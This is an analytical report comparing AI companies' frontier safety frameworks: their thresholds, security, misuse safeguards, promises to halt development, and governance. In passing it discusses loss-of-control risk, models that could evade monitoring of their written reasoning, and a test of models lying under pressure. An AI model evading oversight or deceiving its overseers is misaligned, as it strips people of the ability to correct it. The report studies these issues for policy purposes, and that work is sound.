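Meta's strictest threshold also depends on what else is available. A model reaches "critical" risk only if it "would uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of the scenarios. Meta promised to stop developing such a model if it couldn't reduce the risk. A model is "high" risk if it significantly helps someone towards a scenario without making it possible, according to IoT World Today's *Meta Plans to Limit Release of Risky AI Systems*.

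This is a marginal-risk clause, which measures a model's danger against the tools or models people already have. If another company releases a model that lets a small group carry out one of Meta's biological scenarios, a new Meta model with the same ability would no longer be unique, and might never count as critical. Stelling and colleagues warn that under such standards, one company's lower safeguards also lower the baseline for the others. The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* criticised the phrase for narrowing Meta's thresholds, and found the meaning of "uniquely" unclear.

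The best argument for the clause is that a company should decide whether to withhold a model based on how much harm that would prevent. If attackers can already carry out a scenario with a free model, withholding another may protect few people while depriving everyone else of its benefits. Competition strengthens the argument. Stelling and colleagues report that the Frontier Model Forum has said fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards. The Forum has an interest in the matter because its members include Meta and five other companies with frameworks.

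This argument is much stronger when applied to search engines and textbooks than to rival models. A search engine's existence doesn't depend on what AI companies decide about safety, but a group of companies could all release similar models and each say that its own was not unique. A second dangerous model can also add to the risk if the first has good safeguards or its developer later withdraws it.

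Anthropic dealt with this problem in its first framework. It allowed the required safeguards to be lowered if defences improved or dangerous information became more widely available, but not because of other companies' language models, which Anthropic said was to avoid a "race to the bottom". A threshold can therefore have a baseline that doesn't depend on competitors, and Meta's is weaker in this respect than Anthropic's, published seventeen months earlier. Amazon's wording falls between the two, because it compares a model with "existing tools, such as internet search", which could include a rival's chatbot. By 2025 the companies that had frameworks before the pledge had less reason to criticise Meta, since the versions that Stelling and colleagues scored all made some allowance for competitors.

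### Automated AI research and loss of control

The deadline frameworks are most clearly thinner in the range of threats they cover. Most companies that set thresholds included biological weapons and cyberattacks. They differed much more on whether to include AI systems that automate AI research or escape human control. METR explains that automated research could make dangerous abilities develop too fast for oversight and safeguards to keep up.

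| Company (first version) | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks | Automated AI research | Autonomy or loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General misuse threshold | General misuse threshold | Early idea for a higher level | Threshold |
| OpenAI | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Google DeepMind | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Magic | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
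| Naver | Named only | – | – | Named only |
| Meta | Threshold | Threshold | Considered only when testing other abilities | – |
| G42 | Threshold | Threshold | – | – |
| Cohere | – | Malware named | – | Declined to cover |
| Microsoft | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Amazon | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | – |
| xAI | Example scores | Example scores | – | Named only |
| NVIDIA | Named only | Named only | – | Level of autonomy affects risk rating |

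All three pre-pledge companies, including Google DeepMind (2024), set a threshold for autonomy, and two of them set one for automated research. Of the seven deadline companies, only Microsoft set a threshold for autonomy, and only Microsoft and Amazon set one for automated research. xAI named loss of control as one of its two main categories of risk, but said its plans for testing and limiting that risk were "not yet fully developed".

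The thresholds for automated research also differ in how much warning they give. OpenAI's "high" level starts when a model can do open-ended machine-learning work that would be a significant step towards improving itself. Its "critical" level includes fully autonomous research, such as finding and confirming a way to halve the computing power needed. Amazon has a single threshold, at which AI can replace human researchers and fully automate the development of dangerous frontier models. By then, models could already have been speeding up research for some time.

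The revised pre-pledge frameworks added more numbers. Google DeepMind's version 2.0 has a threshold for AI that substantially accelerates progress, for example to twice the 2020 to 2024 rate. One threshold in the later Anthropic wording that METR quotes is two years' average progress in a single year. Anthropic estimated that effective computing power had grown about 35-fold a year, so two years' growth would be roughly 1,000-fold (35 × 35).

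Meta and G42 left automated research and loss of control out of their lists of dangerous capabilities. Meta said only that its tests would take account of automated research because it might strengthen a model's other abilities. The Center for AI Policy found it strange that Meta covered only misuse when experts expected AI agents, which can act with little supervision, to be a major trend in 2025. Meta gave criteria for including a risk, such as plausibility and severity, but Stelling and colleagues found no explanation of why the risks it left out failed to meet them.

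The pre-pledge companies also score higher on covering known risks, averaging 67% compared with 26% for the deadline companies. This gap is much wider than the one on quantitative thresholds. The pre-pledge companies' scores are again based on revised texts, but OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's first versions already covered all four threats in the table.

Companies have since added some risks to their frameworks and removed others. A later framework from Meta includes loss of control. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework and reclassified autonomous replication as a subject for research.

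### Three frameworks without capability thresholds

METR found no capability thresholds in the frameworks of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA. Naver published its framework in 2024, so the deadline can't fully explain why some frameworks lack thresholds. Naver named the risks of loss of control and misuse, such as making biochemical weapons, but did not describe the level of ability that would require stronger protection.

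NVIDIA and Cohere covered a wider range of harms than most companies, which focused on catastrophic ones. NVIDIA listed large-scale discrimination alongside cyberattacks and CBRN weapons. It scored risks by multiplying likelihood, severity and observability. The Seoul pledge allowed thresholds based on risk estimates, and this kind of scoring can help a company set priorities. But it doesn't let an outsider tell which capability would make a model too dangerous to release without further safeguards.

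Cohere concentrated on risks to the businesses that use its models, such as malware, discriminatory outputs and insecure code. It rated the likelihood and severity of these harms from low to very high, and Stelling and colleagues gave it their highest score, 75%, for prioritizing risks. Cohere explicitly declined to cover radiological and nuclear risks, or models that act autonomously and copy themselves. Cohere said that studies of how likely these abilities are to arise and cause harm used immature and opaque methods, and often lacked a clear account of how the harm would happen or well-developed ways to test for it.

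Cohere at least gave reasons, which Stelling and colleagues did not find in several other frameworks. OpenAI had also doubted the science, calling its own thresholds speculative. But companies write frameworks partly to prepare for abilities that models don't yet have, and evidence about such abilities will usually be incomplete. In 2023 Anthropic responded to the same uncertainty by publishing a provisional test for autonomy and promising to improve it.

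## Safeguards and promises to stop

A capability threshold matters only if the company does something when a model crosses it. Companies make three main promises in the frameworks: to protect the model weights from theft, to limit misuse after release, and to stop deploying or developing a model when those safeguards fall short. As METR points out, measures against misuse work only while the developer keeps the weights secure. And without a promise to stop, a company that can't build good enough safeguards can carry on anyway.

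A promise is firm if it commits the company to a particular action under conditions that someone else could recognise, and discretionary if it lets the company decide later whether or how to act. Stelling and colleagues scored all three promises.

| Framework | Protecting the weights | Limiting misuse | Halting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | 25% | 40% | 10% |
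| **Pre-pledge average** | **35%** | **40%** | **37%** |
| Magic | 6% | 15% | 25% |
| Naver | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| **2024 post-pledge average** | **3%** | **13%** | **18%** |
| Amazon | 74% | 25% | 25% |
| Microsoft | 49% | 25% | 25% |
| G42 | 34% | 30% | 25% |
| NVIDIA | 30% | 19% | 25% |
| Cohere | 19% | 15% | 0% |
| Meta | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| xAI | 0% | 19% | 50% |
| **Deadline average** | **31%** | **23%** | **29%** |

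The scores for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI are for later editions of their frameworks, so the wording of the earlier editions matters as much as the scores.

### Protecting the weights

Amazon described its security in more detail than any other company, filling nearly three pages. It encrypts stored model data with AES-256 GCM, keeps the keys in a certified service, and requires staff to use hardware security tokens to open model data. An auditor could check each of these controls. Stelling and colleagues gave Amazon 90% for naming its controls and 50% for evidence that they are sufficient, partly because it uses formal methods, which prove mathematically that a system behaves as specified. They weighted the first score at 60% and the second at 40%, giving Amazon 74% overall.

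xAI's February 2025 draft is a good example of a discretionary promise: "We intend to implement appropriate information security standards". The draft named the attacker these standards should stop, a "motivated non-state actor", but no control that would do it. By August xAI had changed the wording to say that it had implemented such standards, still without naming any, and it scored 0%. Naver scored 0% because its framework contained no security measures at all.

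Microsoft's 49% reflects controls tied to a capability level. A model with a "high" risk score needs protection against "most cybercrime groups and insider threats", including encrypted weights and restricted access. This resembles the third of RAND's five security levels, which is meant to "thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats", as quoted by METR. Google DeepMind's version 2.0 recommended only the second level for its biological and cyber thresholds. Microsoft was vaguer about "critical" models, writing that the requirements "will likely include" measures such as tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave the network.

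Amazon and Microsoft probably found this part easier to write because both run large cloud businesses. Their customers already expect encryption, access controls and monitoring, so the companies could describe what they already had. Stelling and colleagues similarly suggest that the best security score is much higher than the best score for misuse safeguards because security teams can draw on established practice, while safeguards for deployed AI models lack equivalent precedents. Having a cloud business isn't enough, though, since Google has one too and Google DeepMind scored 25%.

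Amazon's score also has a limitation, because a list of existing controls describes how Amazon protects its models now, but not what it would add for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. For such a model, Amazon promised only to "implement a set of Safety Measures and Security Measures".

Stelling and colleagues separately scored whether each framework sets a security target for every capability threshold. G42 scored highest, with 90%, and Amazon scored 50%. The deadline companies averaged 49% and the pre-pledge companies 45%, so the later frameworks were no worse at describing how strong security had to be.

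G42's targets are ambitious. Theft by criminals, terrorists or state-sponsored groups should already be "highly unlikely" at its second level, and the third has to withstand concerted attempts with state support. G42 described the fourth and highest level in almost the same words as the third, so it is hard to tell what the fourth adds.

The pre-pledge frameworks were not much firmer when first published. In its Beta, OpenAI promised to harden security by the time a model reached "high" risk, but it introduced the list of measures with "This might require" and left the assessment to its own security team. The 40% in the table is for version 2, which requires six kinds of security practice at the "high" level and gives no comparable detail for "critical" models. The Beta might well have scored lower, which would have widened Amazon's and Microsoft's lead.

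Meta's security promise has an unusual limit. Only a small number of experts would have access to a "critical" model, with protections against theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". The limit to what is technically feasible is reasonable, since no company can do more. But "commercially practicable" lets Meta leave out an effective measure that it judges would cost too much or slow the business down. Meta could reject an expensive protection, lose the weights of a dangerous model to thieves as a result, and still have kept its promise.

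Meta didn't attach this limit to its promise to protect "high" risk models against hacking and theft, so the promise is weaker for models that are more dangerous than these. Meta scored 75% for its security targets but only 10% for the measures to reach them.

### Limiting misuse after release

A useful promise about misuse specifies how well the safeguards must hold up, and for which models. Anthropic's revised framework, as METR quoted it in March 2025, does this for models that need its next level of protection. Anthropic must have testers attack the system and show that realistic attackers are "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit information" that would greatly increase their ability to cause a catastrophe. It must also fix successful attacks promptly and specify in advance what evidence would show that the safeguards were working. Anthropic left the methods fairly open,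 but an outsider with access to the test results could argue about whether it had met the standard.

G42 is the only deadline company that set out safeguards for several capability levels in comparable detail. At its second level, even "a determined actor should not be able to reliably elicit" advice on weapons of mass destruction. Safeguards at the third level have to withstand sophisticated attacks, and those at the fourth have to withstand attacks with state support. Stelling and colleagues gave G42 50% for defining its measures, the same as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. G42's overall score for misuse safeguards is lower because it got 0% for evidence that the measures would work, while the other three each got 25%.

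Five other deadline companies (Amazon, Microsoft, xAI, Meta and Cohere) listed measures without specifying which of them apply at which capability level. Amazon's list covers:

- removing data from training that could lead to unsafe behaviour
- training the model to behave safely
- blocking harmful requests and outputs
- making the model resistant to malicious retraining by customers
- responding to incidents.

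These are sensible measures, but Amazon presented them as examples of what it already did, and most would suit any commercial chatbot. A reader can't tell what would change when a model crossed the threshold. In Amazon's defence, it has only one threshold for each type of risk, so it didn't need a series of increasingly strict safeguards. It also promised to test the model again with the safeguards in place, so the list does more than describe existing practice.

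NVIDIA's most specific measure would restrict customers' ability to retrain frontier models without safeguards in its NeMo software, because retraining can make a model refuse fewer dangerous requests.

The first editions of the early and late frameworks differ less than a reader would expect from their scores. OpenAI's Beta also listed only measures that its safeguards "might span", from refusals to alerting distribution partners. Its promise was firmer because it barred the release of any model with a risk score above "medium". Microsoft set a similar target in its section on safeguards, which it would apply "so that the model's risk level remains at medium". For their targets for misuse safeguards, Stelling and colleagues gave Microsoft's framework 10% and the second version of OpenAI's 75%. Microsoft's score looks low, given that its framework described what a "medium" model could do.

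Hardly any company set a numerical target, such as the highest acceptable success rate for attacks. Stelling and colleagues scored every company at 10% or less for measurable targets, and gave xAI 0%. But METR quotes a rule from xAI's August 2025 framework that seems to be one: a model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Outsiders can't check this because xAI keeps the benchmark internal. They can check another of xAI's rules, but it is very lenient. A model passes if it is dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure.

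All the companies did worse on safeguards against loss of control. The pre-pledge companies averaged 22% and the deadline companies 5%. The deadline companies scored low partly because most of them set no threshold for autonomy, but the pre-pledge companies also had few solutions. Google DeepMind's version 2.0 proposed automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning, but left protection against models that could evade this monitoring to future work.

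### Halting deployment or development

In March 2025, METR found that eight frameworks included conditions for halting deployment and seven included conditions for halting development. All three companies that had frameworks before the Seoul pledge included both. Among the companies that wrote theirs for the deadline, Meta, G42 and Microsoft included both, Amazon included conditions only for halting deployment, and xAI, NVIDIA and Cohere included neither.

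The table shows what the companies promised. Anthropic's entry uses the revised wording that METR quoted that month, and Google DeepMind's uses version 2.0.

| Company | Halting deployment | Halting development | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Withdraws a model if temporary measures can't reduce the risk enough | Pauses training of equally capable models until security is ready | Whether temporary measures are good enough |
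| OpenAI (Beta) | Deploys nothing above "medium" risk | Develops nothing further above "high" risk | Whether safeguards have lowered the risk score |
| Google DeepMind | "May" put it on hold | "May" put it on hold | Whether to stop at all |
| Magic | – | Halts if tests for dangerous abilities aren't ready in time | Which tests are adequate |
| Naver | "Should not" deploy in some cases | – | Which cases |
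| Meta | Doesn't release "high" risk models | Stops if it can't reduce a "critical" risk | Whether other barriers to harm remain |
| G42 | "Must" restrict it if misuse safeguards fall short | "Must" pause if security falls short | How far to restrict deployment |
| Microsoft | Pauses if it can't reduce a risk enough | Same as for deployment | How much reduction is enough |
| Amazon | Doesn't deploy without appropriate safeguards | – | Which safeguards are appropriate |

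Two of the firmest statements come from deadline companies. Microsoft wrote "we will pause development and deployment" if it identified a risk that it couldn't sufficiently reduce. G42 wrote that weak security would stop development and weak misuse safeguards would restrict deployment. Google DeepMind, by contrast, wrote that its response "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold".

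Magic's trigger would be the easiest to check. Once a model solved more than half the problems on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, Magic would need a full set of tests for dangerous abilities, and it would halt further development if the tests weren't ready. The threshold is based on ordinary programming ability rather than danger, but it leaves little room for argument about when the company has to act.

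In December 2025 METR also credited xAI with conditions for halting deployment and NVIDIA with conditions for halting development. NVIDIA's credit rests on the phrase "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", which doesn't specify what would make a pause necessary.

Stelling and colleagues' criterion covers a company's promise to pause, how it would pause before the risk became unacceptable, and how it would withdraw a model already in use. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI scored highest, at 50%.

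xAI's score is puzzling. Its August 2025 framework says that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable", so xAI could decide that a risk was justified, or simply choose not to act. G42 and Microsoft, which used "must" and "will", scored only 25%. xAI may have earned extra credit for describing how it would shut down a model in use, but its promise to stop is plainly the weakest of the three. If G42 and Microsoft had also scored 50%, the deadline average would have been 36%, almost level with the pre-pledge companies' 37%.

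### Could Meta ever have to stop?

Meta's promise to stop development sounds firm, but several things have to happen before it takes full effect:

1. Meta finds that a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of its threat scenarios, a test that a rival's equally capable model could prevent it from meeting.
2. Meta pauses development and tries to reduce the risk to "moderate".
3. It looks for other barriers that would still prevent a catastrophe if someone carried out the scenario.
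4. If it finds any, it adds new scenarios to the framework and assesses the model again.
5. If it finds none, development stays on hold until it has adequate safeguards.

Meta could often point to a remaining barrier to biological weapons, because someone with perfect instructions still needs materials and a laboratory. Meta wrote that its tests may take such obstacles into account. A cyberattack needs little more than computers, so Meta's scenario of a fully automated attack on a company network is more likely to be completed. Even then, Meta would have to build such a model before its rivals did for the promise to apply. The promise could therefore matter only in narrow circumstances, and hardly ever for a company that was catching up with others.

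Meta can also avoid a stop by changing its release plans, because its promise covers risks that it can't reduce "in the proposed deployment context". If publishing the weights would be too dangerous, Meta could offer the model only through its own service or keep it inside the company. Either change would reduce the risk and be a good reason to let some work continue. But the weights would then need protection from theft, which Meta promised only as far as was commercially practicable. Together, the two clauses could allow Meta to keep training a model with a critical capability behind security that it considered affordable. G42's wording rules this out, because development has to pause if the required level of security can't be achieved.

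Parts of Meta's promise are stronger than this suggests. Meta promised to pause development while it investigates, before the risk is confirmed. It also promised not to release a "high" risk model until it had reduced the risk, even if the model isn't unique. This rule could matter more in practice than the promise to stop, because Meta often publishes its models' weights and can't take them back.

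### Escape clauses in the earlier frameworks

OpenAI's Beta does better on the same test. Its rule against further development above "high" risk also applies when OpenAI only forecasts that a model will become "critical". As METR quotes it, the rule applies whether or not a rival already has a similar model, so OpenAI would have to stop even if it were catching up. The rule's weakness is that OpenAI judges its own safeguards, and may continue if it can "reasonably assure" itself that doing so is safe.

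Anthropic's revised framework contains the most costly promise. If a model needs stronger security than Anthropic can provide, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, may approve temporary measures that give the same level of assurance, such as moving the weights to an isolated network. If no such measure is adequate, Anthropic says "we will delete model weights", a promise none of the deadline companies made.

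But Anthropic's version 2.2, from May 2025, also contains the kind of marginal-risk clause that its first framework had ruled out. If another developer has a similarly dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own contribution to the risk would be small. Stelling and colleagues found a marginal-risk clause in OpenAI's version 2 as well.

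Outsiders would more easily notice if Anthropic used its clause than if Meta did. Anthropic would have to decide to lower its safeguards, acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. Meta's comparison with other models is part of the threshold itself, so a Meta model could fail to count as critical without the company announcing any change in its standards.

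Google DeepMind's escape clause is broader than either, because it covers the whole framework, while Meta's comparison affects one threshold. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind warned that adopting its protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It reasoned that some safeguards do much less good unless every developer of similarly capable models applies them. This argument is most persuasive for AI that can automate AI research, where Google DeepMind recommended the fourth of RAND's security levels but said the whole field had to adopt it. Protecting one company's model at great expense may achieve little if thieves can take an equally capable one from a less careful company.

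Still, Google had signed the Seoul pledge, whose promise to stop made no exception for what competitors did. Version 3.0 later made the comparison with competitors more specific. According to METR, it allows Google DeepMind to consider its security adequate if, for example, it matches or exceeds that of "other models with similar capabilities or risk profiles". Weak security could then count as adequate if security was weak across the industry.

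### Where the deadline frameworks are thinner

Of the three promises, the deadline frameworks are most clearly thinner on misuse safeguards, where all seven scored below all three pre-pledge companies. But on security, Amazon and Microsoft scored above all three, and on halting, every deadline company except Cohere scored above Google DeepMind.

The main weakness in the deadline group's halting promises is that four of the seven companies had no conditions for halting development in March 2025. But G42 and Microsoft made firmer promises than Google DeepMind did in version 2.0 of its framework. Security varies too much between companies for the average to describe any of them well.

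Even the gap on misuse safeguards is partly due to later revisions. Google DeepMind's first framework hadn't matched its safeguards to its thresholds, and OpenAI's listed only possible measures. If only first editions are compared, the pre-pledge group's advantage is mostly the measures Anthropic had already listed for its next capability level and OpenAI's refusal to deploy anything above "medium" risk.

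## Who decides and who checks

Microsoft promised to pause work on a model if it couldn't sufficiently reduce a risk. Someone at Microsoft has to test the model, and someone has to decide what counts as "sufficiently". If the person deciding is also responsible for launching the model on time, they have a reason to be lenient. If nobody outside the company learns what they decided, Microsoft could break its promise without the public noticing.

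The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued in early 2025 that the frameworks lacked risk governance, meaning rules about who makes decisions about risk and who checks them. Stelling and colleagues reached a similar conclusion, using criteria from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). They argue that other high-risk industries separate the people who assess a risk from the people who decide what to do about it. This separation makes it harder for commercial pressure to override safety.

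A framework can name the person who approves a release and explain how staff should pass bad news up to them. It can assign a risk officer to oversee the work and internal auditors to check it afterwards. It can also provide for the board of directors to supervise management, for outside reviewers to test the company's account, and for the company to report publicly on what happened. A procedure for amendments can stop managers from quietly dropping a rule just before it would apply to them.

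### Who approves a release

OpenAI's 2023 Beta had a clear chain of command. As METR quotes it, a Preparedness team studied the risks, a Safety Advisory Group made recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership decided, "with the option for the OpenAI Board of Directors to overrule". But the advisers were not very independent. According to DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, the chief executive appointed them for a year at a time and could override their advice. The board was therefore the only real check on the chief executive.

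Anthropic also involved its board from the start. The board approved the 2023 policy and had to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board. Google DeepMind's first version was much less developed, and the company added a governance section only in version 2.0. In 2024 METR credited the three early frameworks with "intentions to explore accountability mechanisms", which fits Google DeepMind's framework but understates what OpenAI had written.

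The table uses the text closest to each company's first edition, which for Anthropic and Google DeepMind is a revised version. A dash means neither METR nor Stelling and colleagues describe an arrangement.

| Company | Who decides | Checks inside the company | Checks from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (revised) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Compliance reviews; anonymous reports from staff | Roughly annual review of procedure |
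| OpenAI (Beta) | Leadership, which the board can overrule | Safety Advisory Group | Independent audits of test results |
| Google DeepMind (2.0) | Bodies such as its AGI Safety Council | Same council reviews how staff apply the framework | Possible outside testers |
| Magic | – | Quarterly report to the board | Possible outside advisers |
| Naver | Board or its risk management committee | Working group chooses what to raise with the board | – |
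| Meta | "A leadership team" | Reviewers from several disciplines "as needed" | Experts "where appropriate" |
| G42 | Executives, under a Frontier AI Governance Board | Internal audits; anonymous reports from staff | Annual audits |
| Microsoft | Executive officers or their delegates | Internal audit; protected reports from staff | No firm commitment |
| Amazon | Senior leadership | Testers report any crossed threshold | – |
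| xAI (draft) | – | – | Testing of safeguards |
| Cohere | Chief Scientist | – | Security testing |
| NVIDIA | – | Risk teams that can intervene in launches | – |

Among the deadline companies, Microsoft best explained how it would reach a decision. Staff have to argue in writing that safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium, that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that Microsoft can deploy the model securely. The executive officers must also satisfy themselves that the testers made a good-faith attempt to find the model's full abilities. But these officers can delegate the decision, and Microsoft doesn't limit how junior the delegate can be.

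Amazon's framework has better rules for reporting bad test results. Testers who find that a model has crossed a threshold must report it to the senior vice president for the model's development team, the chief security officer and legal counsel. The senior vice president has an obvious interest in launching the model, so it helps that the other two also receive the report.

Cohere identified its decision-maker more clearly than most. Its chief executive delegates the final say to the Chief Scientist. But a chief scientist usually also leads the research behind the models, so they may be judging their own work. NVIDIA gave separate risk teams "the authority and expertise to intervene" in development timelines and product launches, but didn't identify the teams or explain who decides if a product manager disagrees.

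### Many deciders, few checkers

The governance scores from Stelling and colleagues combine twenty criteria and range from 7% for Cohere to 49% for Anthropic. The companies did far better on some criteria than on others.

The twelve companies' frameworks did best on procedures for deciding whether to develop or release a model. Ten scored at least 50%, and Anthropic, OpenAI, G42, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon each scored 75%. The other two, xAI and Cohere, were vague and scored 10% each.

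The scores for checking those decisions are much lower. The median for having a dedicated risk officer is 0%. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, G42, Microsoft and Cohere scored 25% each for similar roles, and the other eight companies scored 0%. Even Anthropic's officer is not clearly independent, because the person who oversees the policy also approves training and deployment decisions, and so may have to check their own approvals.

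Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. Microsoft scored highest, with 50%, because it placed the framework under its existing "independent internal audit". But Microsoft didn't specify whether the auditors would examine the risks or only check whether staff had followed procedure. The deadline companies and the pre-pledge companies both average about 12% on this criterion.

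The clearest difference is in the role of the board. None of the seven deadline companies scored above 10% for a board committee that oversees risk, compared with 90% for OpenAI and 25% for Anthropic. Microsoft mentioned "board oversight" but didn't say what the board would see or could overturn. Despite its name, G42's Frontier AI Governance Board is a committee of managers, made up of the Chief Responsible AI Officer, the Head of Responsible AI, the Head of Technology Risk and the General Counsel. It earned G42 90% for a management risk committee, a measure on which all three pre-pledge companies scored 0%.

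OpenAI's score is for the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, in which the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees leadership's decisions and the board itself can reverse them. The Beta version had no such committee, but it also let the board overrule management. None of the deadline frameworks clearly gave a board that power.

Naver also scored 90% for board oversight, which seems generous. Its board makes the final decision, but only on issues that a working group chooses to raise, so it may never hear about a serious problem.

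Google DeepMind scored lower on governance than every company that wrote its framework for the deadline, except Cohere. The score is for version 3.0 of its framework, which replaced the names of three councils with "appropriate governance function", but the first version would not have scored much better.

Companies had less excuse for gaps in governance than for gaps in their thresholds, because banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors, while nobody knew exactly how to measure whether a model could help build a biological weapon. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company combining the best governance provisions of all twelve companies would score 75%, against a median of 20%. This is the widest gap in any part of their study, and they suggest the problem may be that companies have not adopted known practices.

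### What outsiders can find out

OpenAI's Beta promised that independent third parties would audit its test results by reproducing them or reviewing the methods. It left the timing to the Safety Advisory Group, though leadership or the board could also request an audit.

G42 made the strongest promise of outside review, committing to annual external audits of its compliance with its framework, and scored 90%. Anthropic scored 75% for a roughly annual review, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had run its tests on time without asking whether the results justified releasing the model. Anthropic expected to revise its list of points for review because nobody had done such a review before. Researchers at GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, have since worked out how independent parties could carry out these reviews.

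An audit also helps the public only if people learn the result. All twelve companies scored 0% on committing to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. G42 could therefore carry out the annual audits it promised without disclosing an unfavourable finding.

The deadline companies compare better on public reporting. Microsoft and xAI scored 75% for disclosing risks, level with Anthropic and OpenAI, while Meta, G42, Amazon and Cohere scored 50% and Google DeepMind 25%. Microsoft promised to publish a model's risk classification along with information about its abilities and tests, leaving out dangerous or commercially sensitive details. Amazon would publish information about its safety tests when it launched a model, so a dangerous model that it used internally but never launched wouldn't trigger a report.

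Employees may be the first to know that a company has broken its own rules. Anthropic and G42 each scored 90% for protecting employees who raise concerns, and both allow anonymous reports. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. Microsoft scored 75% for letting employees report concerns anonymously and protecting them from retaliation.

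Some companies also planned to inform governments. Anthropic would notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protection than its current standard, and G42 would share more detailed information with the government of the United Arab Emirates. Google DeepMind wrote only that it would "aim to" share information with the authorities if a model posed a serious, unaddressed risk to public safety.

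### Who can change the rules

METR found a policy on updates in all twelve frameworks, but in several the policy is only an expectation that the document will change. Meta expected to update its framework "in the future", and Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA were similarly brief. The provisions METR quotes from these four companies don't identify anyone who must approve a change.

If the managers who want to release a model can also amend the framework, they could raise a threshold in the week before the launch. Anthropic's rules make this harder. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, the board approves them, and Anthropic publishes the new text before it takes effect, with a log of the differences. The board has to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust but doesn't need its consent.

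Magic did badly on governance overall but had one of the better procedures. Its board, with input from outside security and safety advisers, must approve any increase in the benchmark score that triggers its full set of dangerous-capability tests.

Two companies that wrote frameworks for the deadline also specified who handles amendments. At G42, the Governance Board proposes them and the Executive Leadership Committee approves them. At Microsoft, the Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews them, and the company discusses possible improvements every six months. But Microsoft committed to publishing changes when it adopted them only "where appropriate", so it could withdraw a promise while outsiders still relied on it. Amazon promised to revisit its framework at least once a year but did not specify who would approve the changes.

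### How METR can find accountability everywhere

METR credited all twelve frameworks with accountability because it counts a stated intention to set up oversight, whereas Stelling and colleagues score each mechanism separately. In Meta's framework, "a leadership team" requests more testing, requires more safeguards or approves the model for release. G42's framework lists the four office-holders on its Governance Board and gives them specific duties, such as investigating possible breaches and reporting serious ones to the company's leadership. METR counts both as accountability, but Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 25% and G42 90% for having a management risk committee.

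Both results are fair. Meta has a group that decides, which is enough for METR's purpose of recording what the frameworks have in common. But while an outsider would at least know whom to ask at G42, they couldn't tell who belongs to Meta's group or whether any of its members would be free to object to a launch.

METR's yes-or-no test also leaves room for judgement. In March 2025 METR found accountability in ten frameworks, but not in those of xAI and NVIDIA. By December it found accountability in both, although only xAI had published a new version. For NVIDIA, METR quoted a passage about risk teams with the power to intervene. That passage could reasonably count either way, since it describes a strong power without identifying who holds it.

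### Rules kept in other documents

Large companies can reply that they already have such rules elsewhere. METR notes that some companies may cover parts of accountability in separate policies. In *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, the Frontier Model Forum likewise asks companies to list their compliance commitments where these are "not covered by other governance materials". Microsoft and Amazon had compliance departments long before they had frameworks, and may have seen little reason to describe them again in the frameworks.

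A company can have more oversight than its framework describes, as OpenAI did. It announced its board's Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, five months after publishing the Beta version of its framework. That version was still in force in February 2025 and didn't mention the committee, but OpenAI (2025) described its oversight of major model releases in a separate update for the Paris summit.

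Google DeepMind may also do more than its framework promises. The Future of Life Institute's December 2025 index placed it with Anthropic and OpenAI, far ahead of Meta and xAI, according to Axios' *AI firms flunk existential risk planning, new report finds* (2025). This ranking is some evidence, but the index covers much more than governance. It also drew partly on a questionnaire, which Google DeepMind answered and Meta didn't, and companies may flatter themselves in their answers.

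Still, the companies that signed the Seoul pledge had promised to show they were accountable by publishing a framework. A private rule may well make a model safer, but outsiders can't check whether the company follows it or know if it stops. General corporate rules may also be poorly suited to frontier models, because an auditor who checks accounts or privacy procedures may lack the expertise and authority to question the launch of a dangerous model. Companies could have addressed much of this problem by briefly describing the relevant rules and explaining how they apply to these models. Microsoft did the first in one sentence about internal audit and board oversight, which is more than Amazon or Meta did.

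## Whether the government deadline caused the difference

The deadline could have led some companies to write worse frameworks than they would have written in their own time, and others to write frameworks that would otherwise not exist. An average score doesn't separate these effects. If a company publishes a thin framework only because it promised two governments that it would, the average falls even though no other framework has got worse.

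### Why a late framework might be thin

In SaferAI's scores, the pre-pledge frameworks average 29% and the deadline frameworks 17%. The obvious explanation is that companies writing for the deadline did the minimum the pledge required. The pledge left most of the content to the companies, so a company could keep its word with little effort by using the standard headings and avoiding anything that might bind it later.

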